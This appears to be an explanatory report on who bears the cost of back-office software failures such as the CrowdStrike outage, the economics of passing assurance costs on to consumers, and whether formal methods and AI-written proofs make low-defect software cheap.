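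Tockey (2024) wrote *Crowdstrike's crowd strike* to the list from Las Vegas airport at the start of a 48-hour delay. Tockey thought CrowdStrike should pay for the two extra days but correctly guessed that its contracts would protect it.

CrowdStrike's lawyer told Delta in August 2024 that CrowdStrike's liability should be less than $10 million, or 2% of what Delta said it had lost. Limits like this are normal in business software. Without them, a supplier might owe one customer more than it earns from all its customers, and it would have to charge everyone more to cover that risk.

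Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. Its most valuable claim is probably gross negligence, a failure to take even slight care, because Georgia courts generally do not let a contract limit liability for it. If Delta proves gross negligence, the case could be worth up to $500 million instead of less than $10 million. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on a single computer. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help.

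In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's request to dismiss Delta's lawsuit, and news outlets disagreed about who had won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its case. ch-aviation wrote that all the claims would proceed except two that had been withdrawn. Transportation Today News' *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised that the judge had dismissed the allegations of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices, and suggested that the contract would limit any damages.

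The court partly granted CrowdStrike's request to dismiss the case, according to the company's annual report. The claims that matter most, gross negligence and computer trespass (using someone's computer without permission), survived. At this stage a judge decides only whether claims could succeed if the facts are as alleged, so neither claim has been proven. In March 2026 the two companies were still exchanging evidence. Until a court ruling or settlement changes this, Delta bears nearly all of its loss.

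United's insurance moved much of its loss to other companies. The airline had to absorb the first $50 million, and it says that seven insurers paid their full shares of the rest. Homesite, the only insurer that refused, is disputing $5 million. *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026) reports that Homesite's complaint alleges United had recovered some of its losses from third parties and counted that money towards the $50 million it had to absorb. Insurance protects an airline from a sudden large bill, but insurers recover what they pay through premiums. They don't give anyone a reason to write better software unless they charge more to customers of careless suppliers or sue those suppliers.

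### What passengers can recover

Passengers have no contract with CrowdStrike. Some sued it for negligence and public nuisance, but a federal court in Texas dismissed their class action in June 2025. The court held that the Airline Deregulation Act, a 1978 law that stops states from regulating airline prices and services, also blocked state-law claims about cancelled flights. An appeal was pending in March 2026.

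The US Department of Transportation classed Delta's cancellations as "controllable", which made the airline responsible for them, according to *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*, an encyclopedia article on the dispute. The department investigated how Delta handled the disruption and closed the case in June 2026. A judge has also allowed a class action by passengers who say Delta wrongly refused them full refunds, 2LT reports.

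United says the law required it to pay for stranded passengers' meals and hotels, and that refusing could have brought penalties of $75,000 per violation. Homesite replies that United called some of the payments "gestures of goodwill" and has not identified a law that made it pay them. What an airline owes its passengers therefore also affects whether its insurers have to pay.

In 2024, the European Union's regulation EU 261 required airlines to look after stranded passengers whatever the cause, and to pay between €250 and €600 in compensation for a late cancellation unless "extraordinary circumstances" had caused it. Walsh complained that airlines bore the whole burden, although the outage was not their fault and no similar rule applied to other industries that had let customers down. Britain's aviation regulator quickly declared the outage extraordinary, but the European Commission and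 other European regulators did not, so airlines elsewhere in Europe could not be sure what they owed.

IATA represents airlines, and its complaint is only partly persuasive. Airlines, unlike passengers, can inspect their software and negotiate with their suppliers. Making an airline pay gives it a reason to choose suppliers carefully and keep spare systems. EU 261 also preserves the airline's right to recover the money from whoever was at fault. But Walsh is right that the airline tends to bear the loss, because that right is worth very little when a contract limits the supplier's liability to a few million dollars.

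### The EU's new liability rules for software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes producers liable for harm from defective products even without proof that they were careless. It explicitly counts software as a product, which the 1985 version had left unclear. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. They cover faulty updates under the producer's control, and a producer cannot use a contract to escape them. On paper, these rules are much tougher than the terms that protect CrowdStrike.

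The directive would nonetheless do very little about an outage like the one in 2024. Only individuals can claim, so Delta and United would get nothing. The damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property used only for work doesn't count, nor do data used for professional purposes. According to the directive's introductory text, purely financial loss should not trigger liability by itself. A passenger who paid for two nights in a hotel, or a phone customer whose bill was wrong, would therefore have no claim under the directive against the software's maker. They would still have to rely on contracts, consumer law or national negligence rules.

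A patient whose condition worsened because a hospital's computers crashed might have a claim, but would have to show that the defect caused the injury. If a scandal like the sub-postmasters' happened in an EU country, someone who became mentally ill after a false accusation might also have a claim. The directive would compensate them for the illness and its consequences, but not for a shortfall they had paid from their own savings.

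## How assurance costs reach consumers

The people who lose most from back-office failures can seldom recover their losses from whoever wrote the software. Preventing the failures also costs money, but defenders of stricter work say consumers would barely notice their share. They argue that millions of people share the cost, so each pays very little, and that producers absorb part of any cost increase instead of adding all of it to their prices. The first claim depends on the total cost and how many people share it, so it holds for some systems and is badly wrong for others. The second depends on how companies set prices, and someone still has to pay the part that isn't passed on to consumers.

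### An aircraft's software, per passenger

Suppose a manufacturer spends $1 billion on the software for a new airliner and sells 1,000 of them. Each aircraft's share is $1 million. If an aircraft makes 50,000 flights in its life with 150 passengers on each, it carries 7.5 million passengers, and the software costs about 13 cents per passenger on each flight.

A billion dollars is probably too low an estimate for a modern airliner's software. In *System Architecture Virtual Integration*, Feiler, Hansson and colleagues (2009) reported that onboard software had doubled in size every four years since the mid-1990s. They projected 27 million source lines for the following decade, at a cost of more than $10 billion, or about $370 a line. At $1,000 a day, the Brazilian flight control program cost roughly $200 a line. Its planners' formula gives about $350 a line for a program of 27 million lines,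 which is close to the projection.

The agreement is partly luck, since an aircraft carries many separate programs rather than one huge one, and much of the code needs less evidence than flight controls do. The projection also comes from an industry project to make aircraft software cheaper, and its members had a reason to stress the expense, so $10 billion may be somewhat high.

Interest matters more than any of this. The manufacturer pays its engineers years before it sells most of the aircraft, and the airline then takes decades to earn back what it paid. Suppose money costs 8% a year, the manufacturer waits eight years on average between paying for the software and selling an aircraft, and the airline recovers the price in equal amounts over 25 years. The wait multiplies the cost by 1.85 and the slow recovery multiplies it by another 2.34:

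1.85 × 2.34 ≈ 4.3

| Software cost | Aircraft sold | Cost per trip | With interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1,000 | $0.13 | $0.58 |
| $10 billion | 4,000 | $0.33 | $1.40 |
| $10 billion | 1,000 | $1.33 | $5.80 |
| $10 billion | 250 | $5.33 | $23 |

The most popular short-haul aircraft sell in the thousands, while Airbus built only 251 A380s, its largest airliner. Feiler and colleagues say that suppliers sell the same subsystem for several types of aircraft, which can reduce this difference in volume.

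These figures cover all the work on the software. If assurance added 55% to 77% to the cost of ordinary development, as it seems to have done in the Brazilian project, it accounts for 35% to 44% of the total, or about $2 to $2.50 of the $5.80 for 1,000 aircraft. Gayle and Lin (2020), in *Cost Pass-through in Commercial Aviation*, put fuel at about 32% of the operating costs of the four major US airlines in 2014, which would be $64 on a trip that costs the airline $200. A passenger would have trouble noticing $2.50 beside that, so the reply is right about airliners, though the margin is much smaller than 13 cents suggests. If the amount of software kept doubling every four years, the margin would eventually disappear.

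### A billing system, per customer

The earlier estimates for raising a 500,000-line billing system from level D to level A ranged from $34 million to $147 million, or as little as $4 million if the company already works carefully. Over ten years, before interest and upkeep, each customer's annual share would be:

| Customers | $4 million | $34 million | $147 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $0.08 | $0.68 | $2.94 |
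| 500,000 | $0.80 | $6.80 | $29.40 |
| 50,000 | $8 | $68 | $294 |

Interest at 8% would raise these amounts by about half, much less than for the aircraft because the company recovers the money sooner.

A national phone company could therefore pay for level A with a few dollars a year from each customer. A rural electricity supplier with 50,000 customers would need up to $294 from each, which might be more than some of them spend on electricity in a couple of months. The two companies need much the same program, since a small supplier's tariffs and taxes can be as complicated as a large one's.

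Small companies can lower their cost per customer by sharing code. If a hundred of them, each with 50,000 customers, bought the same billing product, it would serve 5 million people and cost $0.68 to $2.94 per customer a year. But buyers of billing software usually want changes, and each company has to pay for assuring its own. Suppose assurance costs the same for every line. If each company customised a fifth of the program, the annual cost per customer would rise to between $14 and $61, nearly all of it for the customised part. Customising 1% would double the annual cost per customer compared with the fully shared product.

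The cost to each consumer depends less on how many people share a system than on how many share each line of its code. This makes custom-built systems expensive and gives a small company a good reason to accept a standard product, even if it fits the business imperfectly. However, one fault in that shared product could stop a hundred companies from sending bills.

### How much of a cost increase reaches the price

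Pass-through is economists' term for the share of a cost increase that appears in the price. If a company's costs rise by $1 per customer and it raises its price by 60 cents, pass-through is 60%. The theory grew out of the study of taxes. *Cost pass-through* (2014), RBB Economics' review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, sets out the main results.

In a perfectly competitive market, no supplier is large enough to affect the price. Let D(p) be the amount customers buy at price p, and S(p) the amount suppliers offer. If each unit now costs t more to supply, suppliers behave as though the price were p − t, and the market balances when:

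D(p) = S(p − t)

Pass-through is the rate at which p has to rise with t to keep the two sides equal. It depends on their elasticities, meaning the percentage by which each quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Writing εS for the elasticity of supply and εD for that of demand, both as positive numbers:

pass-through = εS / (εS + εD)

If a 1% price rise makes suppliers offer 2% more and customers buy 0.5% less, pass-through is 2 / 2.5, or 80%. If customers would instead buy 2% less, it falls to 50%. The side that responds more to price pays less of the cost. Few households would give up their phone or electricity over a few dollars a year, so customers in those markets would probably pay most of any cost that rose with the number of people served. If suppliers can serve any number of customers at the same cost each, the elasticity of supply, εS, is infinite and customers pay all of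 it.

This result is the same whether the law requires the supplier or the customer to pay. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) extends the principle to markets with imperfect competition.

A monopolist passes on costs as well. Suppose the highest price anyone would pay is a, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and each unit costs c to supply. The most profitable price is halfway between the two:

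P = (a + c) / 2

A $1 increase in c therefore raises the price by 50 cents. This result depends on the demand curve being a straight line. If demand instead falls by 2% for every 1% rise in price, at every price level, the monopolist's best price is twice its cost, and a $1 cost increase raises the price by $2.

Even when a monopolist passes on only half of a cost increase, its owners and customers together lose more than the increase itself. Suppose a is $100, c is $20 and the monopolist sells one unit fewer for each dollar it adds to the price. It charges $60, sells 40 units and makes $1,600. If c rises to $22, it charges $61, sells 39 units and makes $1,521. The extra cost on those 39 units is $78, but the owners lose $79 and customers pay $39 more for the units they buy. The combined loss is about one and a half times the cost increase, because the higher price prevents some profitable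 sales. The fact that producers would absorb some of a cost is therefore a poor reason to consider it harmless.

### One careful company or a whole industry

A company that voluntarily improves its software has higher costs than its rivals, so it has trouble recovering the extra cost. The table shows how much the market price rises when costs go up by $1 per unit. It uses a standard model in which companies sell identical products, each company chooses how much to supply, and demand is linear.

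| Companies in the market | All of them have the extra cost | Only one has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| 5 | $0.83 | $0.17 |
| 20 | $0.95 | $0.05 |

With n companies, the price rises by n / (n + 1) of a cost they all bear, but by only 1 / (n + 1) of a cost that falls on one of them. In a perfectly competitive market, the company with the extra cost can't raise its price at all. Oxera's *If you don’t know, you can pass* makes the same point about cartels that overcharge only some of the companies in an industry. Those companies may have to absorb the overcharge to stay competitive with the others.

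The results for a company that alone faces a cost vary more than the table suggests. RBB Economics shows that when products differ, the company's pass-through rises with the number of competitors in some models. The review found some evidence that companies pass on more of an industry-wide cost than of one they face alone, but no clear evidence of how much more. A careful supplier could also charge extra if buyers valued its reliability and could recognise it before signing the contract.

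### How a fixed cost gets into prices

All these results concern costs that grow with sales, such as fuel or a tax on each ticket. Most assurance costs are fixed, so they don't change which price is most profitable for the company. In the standard theory, a fixed cost changes the price only if it changes the number of companies in the market.

Suppose five phone companies compete in the way the table assumes. Each customer costs $100 a year to serve, nobody would pay more than $400 a year, and each company has fixed costs of $95 million a year, such as its network. If the companies together lose 40,000 customers for every $1 increase in price, they charge $150 a year and serve 10 million customers between them. Each company earns $100 million a year before fixed costs and $5 million after.

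Now a regulator requires level A billing software. At the low estimate of $34 million over ten years, each company pays another $3.4 million a year and still makes a small profit. None leaves the market, so the price stays at $150 and the owners bear the whole added cost.

At the high estimate of $147 million, each company pays another $14.7 million a year and loses money. One closes, and the price rises to $160 with only four left. The rule costs the remaining companies about $6 a year per customer, but customers pay $10 more, and 400,000 people give up their phones. Each remaining company's profit rises from $5 million to about $34 million.

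In this example, customers pay either nothing for the assurance or far more than it costs, depending on a modest difference in the estimate. Dividing the cost by the number of customers, as the reply does, predicts neither result. Real markets are less abrupt because companies differ, and a struggling one may cut its network spending or merge before it closes.

Many managers don't follow the theory when they set prices. RBB Economics cites a 1995 survey in which 69.5% of 600 American manufacturers based their prices on full costs, including fixed ones. A company that sets next year's price by dividing its expected costs by its expected unit sales will pass on the cost of assurance straight away, at least until a rival undercuts it.

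Software suppliers can also turn a fixed cost into a variable one. A phone company that pays a flat annual fee for billing software has no immediate reason to change its prices, but if the vendor charges 50 cents per subscriber, the phone company's costs grow with each customer and it will pass on some of the 50 cents. RBB Economics explains that the share of a cost that reaches consumers is the product of the pass-through rates at the two stages. If the vendor passes on half of a cost and the phone company passes on 80% of that, consumers pay 40% of the original cost.

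Water companies and electricity networks often have no competitors, and a regulator limits what they may charge. Oxera's *Pass on in regulated industries* (2018) explains that such regulation is meant to make a monopoly behave like a competitive industry, which in theory implies pass-through close to 100%, but that the form of regulation affects the result. If the regulator sets prices to cover actual costs, customers pay for assurance soon after the company does. If it fixes prices for several years, the owners pay until the next review, and whether customers then pay for something like better billing software may depend on whether the regulator decides the spending was necessary.

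Even a cost of a few cents can reach consumers when companies prefer prices that end in 99 cents. Arduini (2026), in *Focal pricing constraints and pass through of input cost changes*, proves that in a simple but general model such habits leave expected pass-through unchanged. For example, if companies change prices only in steps of a dollar and a cost rises by 25 cents, about a quarter of them may add a full dollar while the rest do nothing, so the average increase is still 25 cents. Some customers would then pay four times the average increase, while most would pay nothing extra.

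### What airlines pass on

Airlines are the best-studied industry connected to certified software, although the studies concern fuel and taxes. Gayle and Lin cite earlier estimates by Duplantis (2011) and Toru (2011) of how fuel costs affect fares. *Tax Incidence in Heterogeneous Markets* (Wozny, 2024) examines a Swedish tax on departing passengers and cites Bernardo and colleagues (2024), who studied similar taxes across Europe. *Generalized Linear Competition* (Genakos, Grey and Ritz, 2020) uses ticket prices from 2004 to 2013 to estimate pass-through separately for each large US airline.

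| Estimate | Cost that changed | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Duplantis | Fuel, while airlines kept their capacity constant | 8% |
| Duplantis | Fuel, while airlines were changing their capacity | 89% |
| Toru | Fuel, European airlines | About 99% |
| Wozny | Swedish passenger tax | Nearly all |
| Bernardo and colleagues | European passenger taxes, low-cost airlines | 20% to 56% |
| Genakos and colleagues | Fuel, older US airlines such as Delta | Under 100% |
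| Genakos and colleagues | Fuel, Southwest | Over 100% |

Wozny's study of Sweden has the clearest design. In April 2018, Sweden introduced a tax of 60, 250 or 400 kronor per passenger, depending on the distance, while Denmark and Finland had no such tax. Wozny compared fares from the three countries using worldwide booking records and found that airlines added nearly the whole tax to fares at once. Airlines passed on less where a few of them dominated a route, and more where passengers were less sensitive to price, as business travellers are. Bernardo and colleagues used advertised fares instead of bookings and, according to Wozny, acknowledge that their estimates don't establish cause.

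Fuel is harder to study because its price affects airlines in several ways. Crude oil prices fell by about two thirds between June 2014 and December 2015. The four major US airlines cut their fuel bills by more than 30% from 2014 to 2015, yet average fares fell by less than 5% over the period. Gayle and Lin found that on some routes cheaper oil even went with higher fares. One reason is that many airlines had agreed fuel prices in advance, so their fuel costs fell by less than the market price did. Cheap oil also makes driving cheaper, which affects demand for short flights.

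The two figures from Duplantis are the most useful for aircraft software. An airline with a fixed schedule has seats to fill, and it charges whatever fills them, even if its costs have risen. Once it can cancel routes and return aircraft, higher costs lead it to offer fewer seats, and fares rise. The price of an aircraft, including its software, affects an airline mainly when it decides how many aircraft to buy. So although no airline raises a fare because of the software, passengers probably pay for most of it eventually.

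### Small amounts and what they buy

Consumers may respond to small price increases more than the reply assumes. The Swedish tax averaged 5.7% of the fare, and passenger numbers fell by 9.2%, so each 1% added to the fare reduced passenger numbers by about 1.6%. *Recent European aviation ticket taxes show no measurable impact on traffic*, by the clean-transport campaign group Transport & Environment, reached a different conclusion about more recent taxes. But it covers the recovery from the pandemic, when traffic was changing for many other reasons, and the group accepts that it may have been unable to measure a small effect. Wozny's comparison with neighbouring countries is more convincing, at least for a charge of several per cent.

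For a charge of a dollar or two a year, the better test is whether the customer gets that much value in return. Suppose the main benefit of better billing software is less time spent disputing bills, and an hour is worth $30. With 5 million customers, level A pays for itself if it saves each customer an hour every 10 to 44 years, which seems possible for a company with a bad record. With 50,000 customers, it would have to save each of them two to ten hours every year. Few billing systems are that bad, and a company that had one could fix most of the problems for less money.

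Another problem with the claim that nobody would notice the cost is that it applies equally well to every system a person uses. A household may depend on a hundred back-office systems, including those of its bank, employer, doctor, shops and utilities. If each added $0.68 to $2.94 a year to the household's costs, the total would be $68 to $294. People would notice that, and they would reasonably ask which systems were worth the extra cost.

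Aviation passes the same test fairly easily because its failures kill people. Suppose passengers value preventing a death at $10 million. Assurance that costs $2 to $2.50 a trip is then worth buying if it lowers each passenger's risk of dying by one in 4 to 5 million per trip, which means preventing roughly one fatal crash in that many flights. Carelessly written flight controls would plausibly cause crashes more often than that. A phone bill carries no such risk, so passengers' acceptance of the cost of certified flight software is little guide to what phone customers should pay for accurate bills.

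### A rule for every supplier

A rule that holds every company to the same assurance standard removes the cost disadvantage of careful companies and much of the penalty they face for releasing late. Buyers can also see what the standard is, so they no longer have to guess which suppliers did the assurance work.

The rule has to apply to everyone who sells in the market, including foreign suppliers. If a third of sellers remain exempt, they can keep their prices low and win customers from the companies that comply. Aviation avoids this problem because an aircraft needs approval before it can carry passengers, wherever it was built.

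Even a rule without gaps would burden small companies most, because they have fewer customers to share a fixed cost. Suppose phone companies with 5 million customers each recovered all their assurance costs by raising prices between $0.68 and $2.94 per customer a year. A rival with 50,000 customers and its own billing program would need an increase a hundred times as large. If it matched the large companies' increase instead, it would recover 1% of its assurance costs. It would have to buy a shared product, sell itself to a larger company or close. A new company with an unusual idea for a tariff might never start.

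Some established suppliers would gain if a regulator demanded aircraft-grade evidence. Genakos and colleagues estimated that a carbon price of $30 a tonne would reduce the older US airlines' profits by $234 million and raise Southwest's by $98 million. Southwest's aircraft use less fuel, so its costs would rise less than its competitors' while fares went up across the market. A billing supplier that already writes down its requirements and tests against them would be in a similar position. Its support for the rule would be sincere, but it would also profit from the rule.

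The rule might even increase the harm from a single failure. If small suppliers close and their customers move to a few large ones, each remaining system serves more people. That lowers the cost of assurance per person, but more people lose service when one fails.

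## Whether better methods and AI make low-defect software cheap

Small companies would gain most from a cheaper way of writing reliable software, because they have the fewest customers to share the cost. The British firm Praxis, later called Altran Praxis, long claimed to have one. One of its engineers, Chapman (2005), wrote in *Recent results with Correctness by Construction and SPARK* that "ultra-reliable does not mean ultra-expensive." The company's figures support the narrower claim that a skilled team can produce software with very few defects for less than aircraft software usually costs. AI has since made mathematical proof, an expensive part of such work, much cheaper, but it has helped less with the work that comes before the proof.

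### Correctness by Construction

Praxis's method, Correctness by Construction, aims to keep errors out of a program and, if any get in, to catch them at the next step rather than months later in testing. Barnes (2011) writes in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* that the same work should produce, as a by-product, the evidence a regulator wants.

The team first writes the specification in Z, a notation that uses logic and set theory. Suppose a phone company has a rule that customers who leave mid-month pay for the days they used. It is unclear whether the last day counts. An engineer writing the rule in Z has to decide or deliberately leave the question open. Barnes, who worked at the team's company, thinks many of the benefits come from this extra attention to detail, before anyone runs a checking tool.

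The design then adds detail in small steps. Each document contains only what is new, so a reviewer can compare it with the previous one and find mistakes while they are still cheap to correct.

Programmers write the code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that leaves out features whose meaning is ambiguous. They add contracts, which state what each part of the program needs and guarantees. Software tools turn the code and contracts into verification conditions, small mathematical statements that must all be true for the program to be free of a certain kind of error. For example, a line that divides a bill by the number of days in the period produces the condition that the number of days is never zero. The tools try to prove each condition for every possible input, where a test would check only one. If the tools can't prove a condition, the programmer has to find out why.

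Some of these proofs can be done without knowing the business. The CrowdStrike outage began when a program read past the end of a block of memory. SPARK's tools check for that mistake in any program, whether it detects attacks or calculates phone bills.

The tools also leave fairly little for people to do. On SAWCS, a Praxis project, the code produced 18,655 conditions to prove. The December 2002 tools failed to prove 1,025 of them. The January 2005 version took 82 minutes and left 515 unproved, less than 3%.

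### Five projects and their defect rates

Chapman gives the size, speed and defect rate of five projects. CDIS displays information for air traffic controllers, SHOLIS advises a ship's crew on helicopter operations, MULTOS CA issues digital certificates for smart cards, and Tokeneer controls the door of a secure room. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the others.

| Project | Year | Source lines | Lines per day | Defects per 1,000 lines | Person-days | Defects |
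|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDIS | 1992 | 197,000 | 12.8 | 0.75 | 15,400 | 148 |
| SHOLIS | 1997 | 27,000 | 7 | 0.22 | 3,900 | 6 |
| MULTOS CA | 1999 | 100,000 | 28 | 0.04 | 3,600 | 4 |
| SAWCS | 2001 | 39,000 | 11 | 0.05 | 3,500 | 2 |
| Tokeneer | 2003 | 10,000 | 38 | 0 | 260 | 0 |

Even the worst of these defect rates, for CDIS, is about a fifth of the 3.6 defects per thousand lines that Boehm's figures imply for the highest reliability rating. The comparison makes Praxis's software look somewhat better than it is if the company's counts cover only defects found after delivery, as the Tokeneer count does, because users never run into some faults.

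The speeds are less remarkable. CDIS, SHOLIS and SAWCS were developed at about the 2009 rate for level A, and MULTOS CA and Tokeneer at rates in the range for levels C and D. So Praxis was about as fast as other careful developers or several times faster, depending on the project, but the table doesn't compare it with an ordinary company that doesn't write down its requirements.

At Tokeneer's rate and $1,000 a day, a billing system of 500,000 lines would cost $13 million. At the rates for CDIS, the project nearest in size, it would cost $39 million and have 375 defects. Under one of the earlier estimates, ordinary development of the same system would cost at most $4 million. Chapman challenged buyers to demand fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines for less than $100 a line, with a warranty. At that price the billing system would cost up to $50 million, which is reasonable for flight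 controls but not cheap for a billing system.

Barnes claims, more modestly and more plausibly, that a company already bound by a strict standard can sometimes meet it more cheaply with formal methods than by relying on tests. Most back-office companies face no such standard, so formal methods would add to their costs instead of replacing more expensive testing.

### The Tokeneer experiment

The US National Security Agency (NSA) funded the Tokeneer project to test whether a developer could meet level 5 of the seven Common Criteria levels at a reasonable cost. Praxis rebuilt one part of an existing research system, the program that controls entry to a room of computers. A user inserts a smart card and puts a finger on a reader. The program checks the card's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the one stored on the card. If they match, it writes a short-lived certificate to the card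 for using the computers inside and unlocks the door.

Barnes, Chapman and colleagues (2006), in *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software*, report how a team of three, all working part time, spent 260 person-days:

| Activity | Person-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28.6 | 11% |
| Requirements | 26.0 | 10% |
| Specification | 31.2 | 12% |
| Design | 39.0 | 15% |
| Core code and proof | 75.4 | 29% |
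| System testing | 10.4 | 4% |
| Support software and integration | 41.6 | 16% |
| Acceptance | 7.8 | 3% |

The team spent more time on requirements, specification and design than on code and proof. The specification alone ran to about 100 pages. Once it was ready, the team wrote the core code quickly, at 203 lines a day. At that rate, the 9,939 lines would have taken about 49 days, leaving roughly 26 days, a tenth of the project, for the proofs.

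Dividing 9,939 lines by 260 days gives the headline figure of 38 lines a day. This slightly understates the rate for the core, because the 260 days include time spent on support software. Without that time, the rate would be about 46. But the 260 days leave out the work of SPRE, an American firm that built the simulated card readers and doors and did the independent testing. System testing took only 4% of the 260 days, whereas Barnes and colleagues say it normally takes 25% of a Praxis project. With the normal share of testing, Tokeneer would have taken about 333 days, at 30 lines a day.

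SPRE simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks, including rare events such as someone asking to enter while the clocks changed. It found two failures that counted against the core, but both were omissions from the user manual, so Praxis reported no defects.

The NSA also changed a requirement partway through the design to test how the process handled changes. The new requirement allowed users who still held a valid certificate to enter without another fingerprint check. One planned change is a mild test compared with the changes in tariffs and taxes that a billing company has to keep up with.

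In 2008 the NSA released the project's documents and code to the public, and by 2011 reviewers had found five defects in the core. Two were harmless as the code stood, but three could have weakened security. Barnes explains how the team might have caught those three. Newer tools on their strictest settings would have found one, and finishing the proofs of the security properties would have found another. Studying which code the tests had run, the kind of measurement DO-178C requires, might have revealed the third.

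Five defects in 9,939 lines is 0.5 per thousand lines, or 0.3 counting only the three serious ones. Both rates are excellent, but they are several times those Chapman gives for MULTOS CA and SAWCS. Those systems may have had more defects than anyone noticed, because few programs get as much scrutiny as Tokeneer did.

The same engineers wrote the support software to good ordinary standards, without a formal specification or SPARK, and reviewers later found the most significant errors there. But the engineers wrote it at 88 lines a day, about twice as fast as the core. The core was slower partly because it was harder and its figure included work on requirements and management. If the method caused most of the remaining difference, careful work cost up to twice as much per line, about the same increase as manufacturers describe for level A.

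### Whether other companies could do the same

Praxis sold the method, so it had a commercial interest in reporting good figures. The Tokeneer result is the best protected against bias, because NSA staff helped write the report and another firm did the reliability testing. Only Praxis's own reports support the other four results.

Some outside evidence comes from Andy German's checks of the C-130J's software, in which SPARK code had the lowest anomaly rate of the languages used. All that software had been through a strict process, so the comparison isolates the effect of the language better than Praxis's own figures do, although programs in different languages may also have done different jobs. Even the SPARK code had about four anomalies per thousand lines, eight times the rate of defects later found in Tokeneer. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because many anomalies are harmless,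 but the gap is consistent with Praxis's view that no single technique is enough. A billing company that adopted SPARK but skipped the specification would probably get much less for its money.

Skill greatly affects how much effort a proof takes. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* describes two teams that each verified one of two nearly identical Java methods. One team needed about 2.5 person-days and the other about 30. Praxis had engineers with years of practice, and Barnes and colleagues admit that the learning curve is steep for many organisations. Chapman mentions that student interns learnt the method in the summer of 2004, which is encouraging but gives little indication of how much they produced.

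Tokeneer was also small and unusually clear. Praxis was rebuilding something that already existed, and the Z specification was the smallest it had written for a system's full behaviour. By 2011 Praxis had completed a system of about 150,000 lines of SPARK, so the method can handle much larger programs, though not necessarily at 38 lines a day. It also helped that the customer, the NSA, had someone fluent in Z, who reviewed the specification with people who understood the door and the cards. Barnes and colleagues say that a customer can learn to read Z adequately in a few days. A billing company would have to persuade its tariff managers and tax advisers to learn it, or rely on an English summary that lacks the precision the company paid for.

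Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, doubted the quality of the code itself. In *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (Spinellis, 2008), he describes spending less than an hour on one of the largest files. The file listed 17 log file names one by one, though a couple of lines in C or Java would have generated them. Changing the location of the logs would mean editing 17 lines, and the repetition inflated the number of lines written per day. His examples cover only about 40 lines, so they barely affect the productivity figure unless the rest of the program is similar, but they show how much a rate in lines per day depends on style.

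His more serious complaint was about a variable that records whether the log has ever failed. Nearly everywhere, the program sets the variable if something goes wrong and then leaves it set. But when the program deletes a log file successfully, it clears the record of any earlier failure, and when a deletion is the first operation to fail, it doesn't record the failure. Spinellis thought this was a logic error and invited readers to prove him wrong. If he was right, a security guard could have looked at a damaged log and seen no warning. A proof that the program never crashes wouldn't catch such an error, because it doesn't cause a crash.

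### The cost of proving everything

The Tokeneer team proved that its code was free of certain errors and had some of the required security properties. The developers of seL4 went much further, proving that their code always meets its specification and never crashes. seL4 is a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do.

*The HACMS program* reports that seL4 has 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof, and took 13 person-years of work. At 220 working days a year, that is about 3.5 lines of code a day, and at $1,000 a day the total is $2.9 million. Work on Tokeneer's core went about eleven times as fast. At seL4's rate, the 500,000-line billing system would cost $143 million, close to the top of the range for level A testing and paperwork. At these rates, a customer who can afford the most expensive kind of certification could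 afford a complete proof instead.

seL4 may also be an expensive example. certiKOS, a smaller system in the same comparison, had 2,000 lines of code and took one person-year, about nine lines a day. *The HACMS program* suggests that seL4 cost more because it is robust enough for industry, whereas most of the other systems are research prototypes.

The "complete" proof covers only the seL4 kernel. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) points out that seL4's designers kept the kernel very small, leaving complex jobs such as memory management outside it.

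Verifying a financial program had a similar cost per line. *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract* reports seven person-weeks of work for about 100 lines of code that accept deposits of the cryptocurrency. The engineers found several bugs in the program and its compiler, and had to verify the program again after each correction. At the same rate, verifying the 10,000 lines of stable ledger arithmetic in the earlier billing example would cost $3.5 million, or 7 cents per customer per year over ten years for a company with 5 million customers. The largest companies may have been able to afford to prove the ledger even before AI, although proving the whole billing system was never realistic for most companies.

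### AI that writes proofs

AI is well suited to writing proofs because a computer can check them. Programs such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle accept a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. If an AI system makes a hundred wrong attempts, the checker rejects them all, and people can rely on a proof that passes without trusting the AI.

Earlier AI systems for Coq had proved between about 12% and 48% of the theorems that researchers gave them. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to prove all the theorems in their test. They removed the experts' proofs from the four core modules of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, and had the model write new ones. The model worked on one lemma, or intermediate result, at a time. If Coq rejected a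 proof, the model received the error and tried again, up to 30 times.

The system proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79% of them at the first attempt. The average lemma took just over five minutes and the hardest took 4.7 hours. Kan and colleagues say that a single such lemma can take an expert hours or even days. The whole run took about 380 hours, or 16 days, without human intervention. The system also proved 217 lemmas about the standard libraries of Rust, a programming language that many companies use.

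However, experts had already stated every lemma and arranged thousands of them in an order that made each one manageable. Dividing the material into smaller steps helped. Claude's first attempt succeeded 76% of the time on 49 lemmas from three Coq files, and 90% of the time on the Lean version, which divides the same material into 72 smaller lemmas. The original Iris proofs are also public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues reply that its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases, and that nobody had yet written the 72 Lean proofs.

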